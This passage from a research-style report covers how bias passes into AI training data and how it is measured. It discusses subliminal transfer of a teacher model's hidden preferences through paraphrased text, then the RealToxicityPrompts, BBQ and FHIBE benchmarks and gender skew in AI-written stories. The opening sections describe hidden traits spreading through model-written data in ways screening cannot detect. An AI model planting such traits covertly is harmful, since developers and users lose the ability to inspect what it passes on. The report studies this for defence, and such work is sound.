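The closest test to rewriting web pages is *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which used paraphrased sentences instead of lists of numbers. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained a word related to the animal. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. To isolate the effect of paraphrasing itself,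 they trained another copy on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal.

Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result could have been due to chance. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", its students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points.

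This is worrying for a project like SafeLM because even a faithful, well-meaning rewrite could carry its writer's preferences. However, the experiment covered only one model and only animals, and no person checked the paraphrases for subtle differences in meaning. Gisler and colleagues note that evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. In one case they cite, ordinary answers to questions kept some association with the trait even after filtering.

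SafeLM is probably at low risk of subliminal learning because its rewriter, Llama, had a different design, and SafeLM started from random parameters and updated all of them in training. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, reports that the numbers associated with a preference differ even between models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text written by an earlier version of itself.

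Inspecting the text is not enough protection in that case. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that no screening method tested so far reliably detects or removes a hidden bias, even when the inspector knows what to look for. It is more practical to test the rewriter for prejudice and violent tendencies before using it, choose one unrelated to the model being trained, and record which model wrote each document.

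### What is untested in the largest models

The largest models in these safety experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which makes it hard for researchers outside large companies to repeat the experiments on bigger models, or even at the same size with different random starting points.

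The limited evidence on scale is encouraging. Compared with ordinary training, the comments that Minder and colleagues added reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 2 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 18 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so it is unclear whether model size or the extra text explains the larger reduction. SafeLM's ablation covers only one model size.

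Leading developers also do much more post-training, including long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues included this stage. Reinforcement learning could erase the effects of safety data in pretraining, or make them more valuable because the model would start this stage with better habits.

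Researchers have not yet tested for subliminal learning in a full pretraining run on rewritten text. They could have a neutral model and a prejudiced copy of it rewrite the same pages, train a new model from scratch on each version, and compare how the new models treat the group that the copy is prejudiced against. The result would matter most for developers who are running short of text and rewrite it with a model closely related to the one they are training. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* gives them a reason to do so, since it found that models with up to 3 billion parameters performed better when they trained on rewrites of their own pretraining data by a model of the same size.

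## Building tests for learned bias: BBQ and FHIBE

A developer who filters or rewrites training data needs to know whether the resulting model is less prejudiced. They can test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The score depends on what the benchmark's builders chose to ask and which answers they counted as good.

### The worst of 25 continuations

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is an early benchmark for abusive language, which Li and colleagues later used on their 4chan models. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare, so they chose 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and had models continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest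 score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. They also counted how often a prompt led to at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

GPT-3's expected maximum was 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.52 for harmless ones. Half of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. This sounds alarming, but a small risk adds up over 25 attempts. If each continuation has a probability $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic result is

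$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

which reaches 50% when $p$ is only 2.7%. A worst-case measure makes sense for a product with millions of users, but it says little about a typical answer.

Scores are also not comparable when the number of attempts differs. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, and the best appeared to be PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model as it writes. The share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation was 48% for ordinary GPT-2 and 17% with PPLM. But PPLM was so slow that they generated only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If all prompts carried the same risk, that difference alone would have lowered GPT-2's figure from 48% to 23%. Further training on harmless web text also lowered it to 23%, and that result is more trustworthy because it used all 25 attempts.

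The benchmark inherits Perspective's faults, including its bias against African American English. Perspective's scores also correlated less strongly with the researchers' own judgements on text by GPT-2 (0.65) than on web pages (0.83). Because toxicity scores miss prejudice expressed politely, developers also need tests for stereotypes.

### Flaws in early stereotype tests

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the tests behind several of the BLOOM and BabyLM results, check which of two similar sentences a model prefers. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined these two benchmarks and two others that test how models interpret pronouns. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured. Some pairs did not express a real stereotype, or expressed one that harms nobody. In others, the sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned,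 so a model might prefer one for an unrelated reason.

Such flaws can make a biased model look fair. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 70% of the valid pairs, but 40% of the pairs are meaningless and it chooses between those at random. Its score is then

$$0.6\times 70\%+0.4\times 50\%=62\%$$

which is closer to the supposedly unbiased 50%. Comparisons between models may still be informative if the flaws affect them equally, but a score near 50%, like BLOOM's, is weak evidence that a model has no bias.

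### How BBQ asks its questions

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, avoids some of these problems by asking questions that have a correct answer. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates and filled them with different group labels and names to make 58,492 questions. The questions cover nine categories, including age, disability, religion and physical appearance, plus two combinations of categories, such as race with gender. Each template targets a stereotype for which the researchers had found evidence of harm in sources ranging from research articles to personal blogs.

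In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model has to say who is bad at maths, and can choose the girl, the boy or "unknown". The text does not give the answer, so "unknown" is correct. Another version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes the girl the correct answer. Other versions reverse these facts, so the stereotyped answer is correct in half of the versions that include them.

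Each version also comes with the opposite question, who is *good* at maths. A model that simply prefers the word "girl" would look prejudiced if it were only asked who is bad at maths, but across both questions it gives the stereotyped answer half the time and gets a bias score of zero. BBQ also swaps the order in which the two people appear and uses ten wordings for "unknown", in case a model reacts to one phrase.

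Five crowd workers answered a sample of questions from every BBQ template, and a template was rewritten if fewer than four of them chose the intended answer. In a later check of 300 questions, individual workers were right 95.7% of the time, and the majority answer was right 99.7%.

### The two bias scores

When the text gives the answer, the bias score is

$$s_{\text{DIS}}=2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}\right)-1$$

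where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name a person and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is how many of those fit the stereotype. The score runs from −100% (every named answer goes against the stereotype) to 100% (every one fits it). When the text leaves the answer open, the researchers calculate the same quantity from those answers and multiply it by the error rate:

$$s_{\text{AMB}}=(1-\text{accuracy})\left[2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}}\right)-1\right]$$

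The table shows invented results for a model that answers 200 questions of each kind.

| | Answer left open | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 120 | 5 |
| Fits the stereotype | 60 | 105 |
| Goes against it | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 91.5% |
| Bias score | 20% | 7.7% |

In the first column, 60 of the 80 named answers fit the stereotype and 20 go against it, which gives (60 − 20) / 80, or 50%. Multiplying by the error rate of 0.4 gives 20%. Every named answer is wrong when the text leaves the question open, so this is the same as dividing the difference of 40 by all 200 questions. In the second column, the model got 95 of the 100 questions right where the stereotype was true and 88 of the 100 where it was false, so it made more mistakes when the facts contradicted the stereotype.

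Multiplying by the error rate makes sense because a bias that appears more often does more harm, but it can hide a strong bias in a model that usually answers "unknown". If a model answers "unknown" 190 times out of 200 and gives the stereotyped answer the other ten times, it scores only 5%, although it followed the stereotype every time it named someone. A model that always answers "unknown" gets a bias score of zero on the open questions but gets every other question wrong. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, calls this kind of neutrality "vacuous neutrality". Developers should therefore publish both accuracies along with both bias scores.

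Averages can hide prejudice too. If a model scores 30% on one stereotype and −30% on another in the same category, the category's score is zero. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased. They also warn that BBQ's stereotypes come from the English-speaking United States.

### What BBQ found, and what it can still measure

UnifiedQA, the best of the original models, answered 77.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. No model exceeded 67.5% on the open questions. The more capable models' errors on these questions were more likely to fit the stereotype, with the share rising from 56% for the weakest model to as much as 77% for UnifiedQA. In one template about two students' rooms, UnifiedQA named the fat student as the sloppy one 80.1% of the time and never named the other student. This template has only 72 questions,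 so the exact figure matters less than the pattern.

Recent models do much better. Wizwand's *Question Answering on BBQ (Accuracy and Token Usage)*, which tracks published results, lists accuracies of 95.1% for GPT-5 and 96.1% for Qwen3 in November 2025, about the same as an individual crowd worker's. The one-point gap is weak evidence that Qwen3 is less prejudiced, because some of the remaining mistakes may come from faulty questions. A model with high overall accuracy can also still be biased. Half of the questions are open, so if all of GPT-5's errors were on those, it would have got 9.8% of the open questions wrong, and its bias score on them could be anywhere from −9.8% to 9.8%.

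BBQ can still distinguish between weaker models and between methods for reducing bias. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses it to compare such methods, and Wizwand's *Bias Evaluation on BBQ (Averaged across Gender, Nationality, Religion)* lists results from February 2026 ranging from 52.6% to 87.7% on the open questions. The top entry apparently got only 73.0% of the other questions right, while an entry with 54.5% on the open questions got 91.2%. Some of the apparent reduction in bias may therefore come from answering "unknown" more often.

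Leading developers still use BBQ. Anthropic included it in its June 2026 documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 and reported that the model performed similarly to earlier models on bias. For models this capable, BBQ is less useful for deciding which company's model is fairest than for detecting when a new version has become worse.

### Checks for anyone building a test

The flaws in the early tests suggest that test builders should begin by writing down the harm they want to measure, who suffers it and in what use of the system. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues recommend a similar process for examining datasets. They suggest asking who is in the data, what content it contains and how the people and content are associated, then choosing measurements according to the risks. They advise starting with general questions, because testing every combination of group and subject would produce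 too many results to use.

The people a stereotype targets should help decide which items belong in the test. BBQ's builders consulted first-hand accounts of harm, but their crowd workers checked only whether each question had a clear answer. Wheelchair users, for example, might have pointed out prejudices that the builders had not thought of. Other people should then check each item for errors, and the versions of an item being compared should differ in only one way.

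Developers also have to keep the test out of the training data. BBQ is public, and its questions come from only 325 templates, so a model trained on them could learn the expected answers without becoming less prejudiced elsewhere. Searching the training data for phrases from the templates would reveal exact copies. Writing new questions in the same format is a better check, because a model that scores 95% on the old questions and 80% on equally difficult new ones has probably learned the old answers.

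### FHIBE, an image test built with consent

Tests that use photographs of people raise the problem of consent again. Many researchers have tested vision systems for bias on pictures scraped from the web, using other people's guesses about the race and gender of those shown. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), an alternative that Sony's AI research company built. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

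Sony recruited participants through companies that manage crowd workers. It told these companies not to pay people for recruiting others, because that could lead to pressure. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, so that they could understand the consent form. Before signing up, they learned the pay range and that their pictures would be public and might be misused, for example to make deepfakes. Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that.

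FHIBE participants could submit photographs they already had, and they described themselves rather than having annotators do it. They gave their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and could add their own words or decline some questions. Sony asked for pronouns because people share them more openly than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. It also asked about height, weight, disability and pregnancy, but publishes only totals for these. Participants described the weather, the lighting and their own pose, while annotators marked 33 points on each body and outlined parts such as arms and hair.

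Anyone in the pictures can withdraw at any time and keep the payment. Sony aims to process a request within 30 days, then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Sony can contact these users because they had to register, unlike the people who hold old copies of Tiny Images. Sony warns in the consent form that it can't undo what others have already built or published using the pictures. Users agree not to identify anyone in the pictures, and not to train AI systems on the data except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

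### What FHIBE revealed about existing systems

Xiang and colleagues tested systems for eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. Systems tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were many exceptions, however. One face detector did best on lighter-skinned women of African ancestry, while another did worst on men with the same ancestry and skin type. (The researchers sorted people by pronouns, so "women" here means people who use "she".)

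The detailed annotations helped explain such gaps. Face detectors missed men more often than women, partly because one detector had trouble with bald heads. Systems that compare two faces did worse on women, whose hairstyles varied more. A developer could respond by making the system handle different hairstyles better, without collecting more pictures of women.

The annotations also helped explain a contradiction between two benchmarks. Systems that detect people did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, a scraped dataset. For one system, the difference in FHIBE disappeared when the researchers included only pictures that showed most of the body. A developer who relied on either benchmark's average could have blamed skin tone for a difference caused by pose or by objects blocking the view.

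FHIBE also revealed stereotypes in general-purpose models. When CLIP had to choose a description for each picture, it gave people who use "he" a gender-neutral label with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes gave a person's occupation as "prostitute" or "drug dealer". When researchers asked what crime someone had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, although none of the pictures showed a crime.

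### The cost of consent

Sony collected 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. Sony released only 10,318 of the pictures, so each released picture cost about $74, not counting the time of 25 staff who worked on the project. At $10.75 per picture, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost $4.3 billion before any checks. Collecting pictures with consent at these prices is affordable for a test but not for training a large image model, unless someone finds a much cheaper method.

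FHIBE's small size also limits the test. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures in each. With nine pictures, one mistake changes the accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so the researchers compared only groups with at least ten people when they looked for the largest gaps.

Scraped datasets are more varied than FHIBE. On the Vendi score, which measures how different a dataset's pictures are from one another, FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with 86.2 to 151.2 for three scraped datasets and 28.7 to 41.9 for two others collected with consent. People in FHIBE's pictures are usually centred and close to the camera, which makes them easier to detect, and many systems did better on FHIBE than on scraped pictures. Tests on FHIBE may therefore underestimate errors in real use. But 44.7% of its pictures come from Africa,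 compared with 3.0% or less in the scraped datasets, so tests on FHIBE can reveal failures that tests on scraped datasets would miss.

Fair pay also attracted fraud. Some people seem to have sent in photographs of strangers, perhaps because the data companies paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. The team removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, which left fewer older and lighter-skinned people in the dataset. The team then searched online by hand for a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, or 3.5%. At that rate, the same search would find pictures of about 57 of the 1,617 people outside the sample. Some of these people may have posted the pictures themselves, but a few people in FHIBE may never have consented to being included.

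None of these problems is a good reason to return to scraping for tests, since a scraped dataset has no consent to verify. But the costs are an obstacle for smaller groups, and sharing one well-made test is much cheaper than having every developer build its own. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 30 dataset curators, argues that the problems of fair curation call for changes across the field.

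### Female characters missing from AI-written stories

In BBQ, "unknown" is the right answer when a text does not say who did something. A story has no right answer, and always avoiding the question can have drawbacks. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six leading models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. They used seven animals and four places, such as a farm and a kitchen, and collected 23,800 stories of up to three sentences. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, 1,327 people had completed almost the same line.

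| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

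Across the models, 9,673 stories had a male animal and 513 had a female one. More than half of the female animals were cats. The choice of measure changes which model looks fairest. Mistral wrote only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, but it looks fairer than Claude (27.7 points against 30.5) if the female share is subtracted from the male share, as BBQ's score for open questions would do. This measure hides the imbalance because Mistral often avoided giving its characters a gender.

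Finkley and colleagues calculate that models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but the people's stories were all set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, which makes the gap closer to fivefold. Another 31.6% were male, also a smaller share than in the people's stories. The people were readers of a data journalism site and may not be typical. Even so, about 92% of the gendered animals in the models' river stories were male, compared with 75% in the people's.

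Children's books are one possible source of this skew. According to Walsh (2025), in *Animal characters*, male animal characters were twice as common as female ones in about 300 popular picture books. That alone would not explain a ratio of 19 to 1. The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and that this removed female characters more than male ones. They couldn't test this on closed models, but someone could run the same prompts on OLMo, an open model, before and after post-training.

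They recommend that developers aim for a more equal mix of characters instead of neutrality. This seems right for stories, where readers lose something if girls never appear, but it would be wrong for BBQ's questions, where choosing the girl half the time would mean making unsupported claims about her. Developers therefore have to teach a model when to leave a question open and when to invent an answer.

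### Whether scores predict harm

There is only weak evidence that benchmark scores predict harm in use. A model that shows little bias on one test often shows more on another, as GPT-4 did on Bai and colleagues' word-pairing task. Newer models show the same pattern. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) tested models on realistic open-ended questions and found GPT-5 the least biased, yet its successor, GPT-5.1, wrote the highest share of male characters in the animal stories. These results come from different versions of the model, but the two tests also measure different things.

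*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, a review of fairness testing, argues against ranking models at all, because no model can be the "most fair" when each application has different needs, and because rankings encourage developers to optimise for the score. The review still considers benchmarks useful for understanding a model's behaviour. A bad score is a good reason to investigate, but a good one shows only that the model passed that test.

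A stronger study would test several systems already in use, such as tools that summarise job applications, to see whether those with worse benchmark scores also treat applicants less equally. Until there is such evidence, developers should test the task their users will perform. For example, a company that sells a children's story app can count the girls and boys in a sample of the stories it generates.
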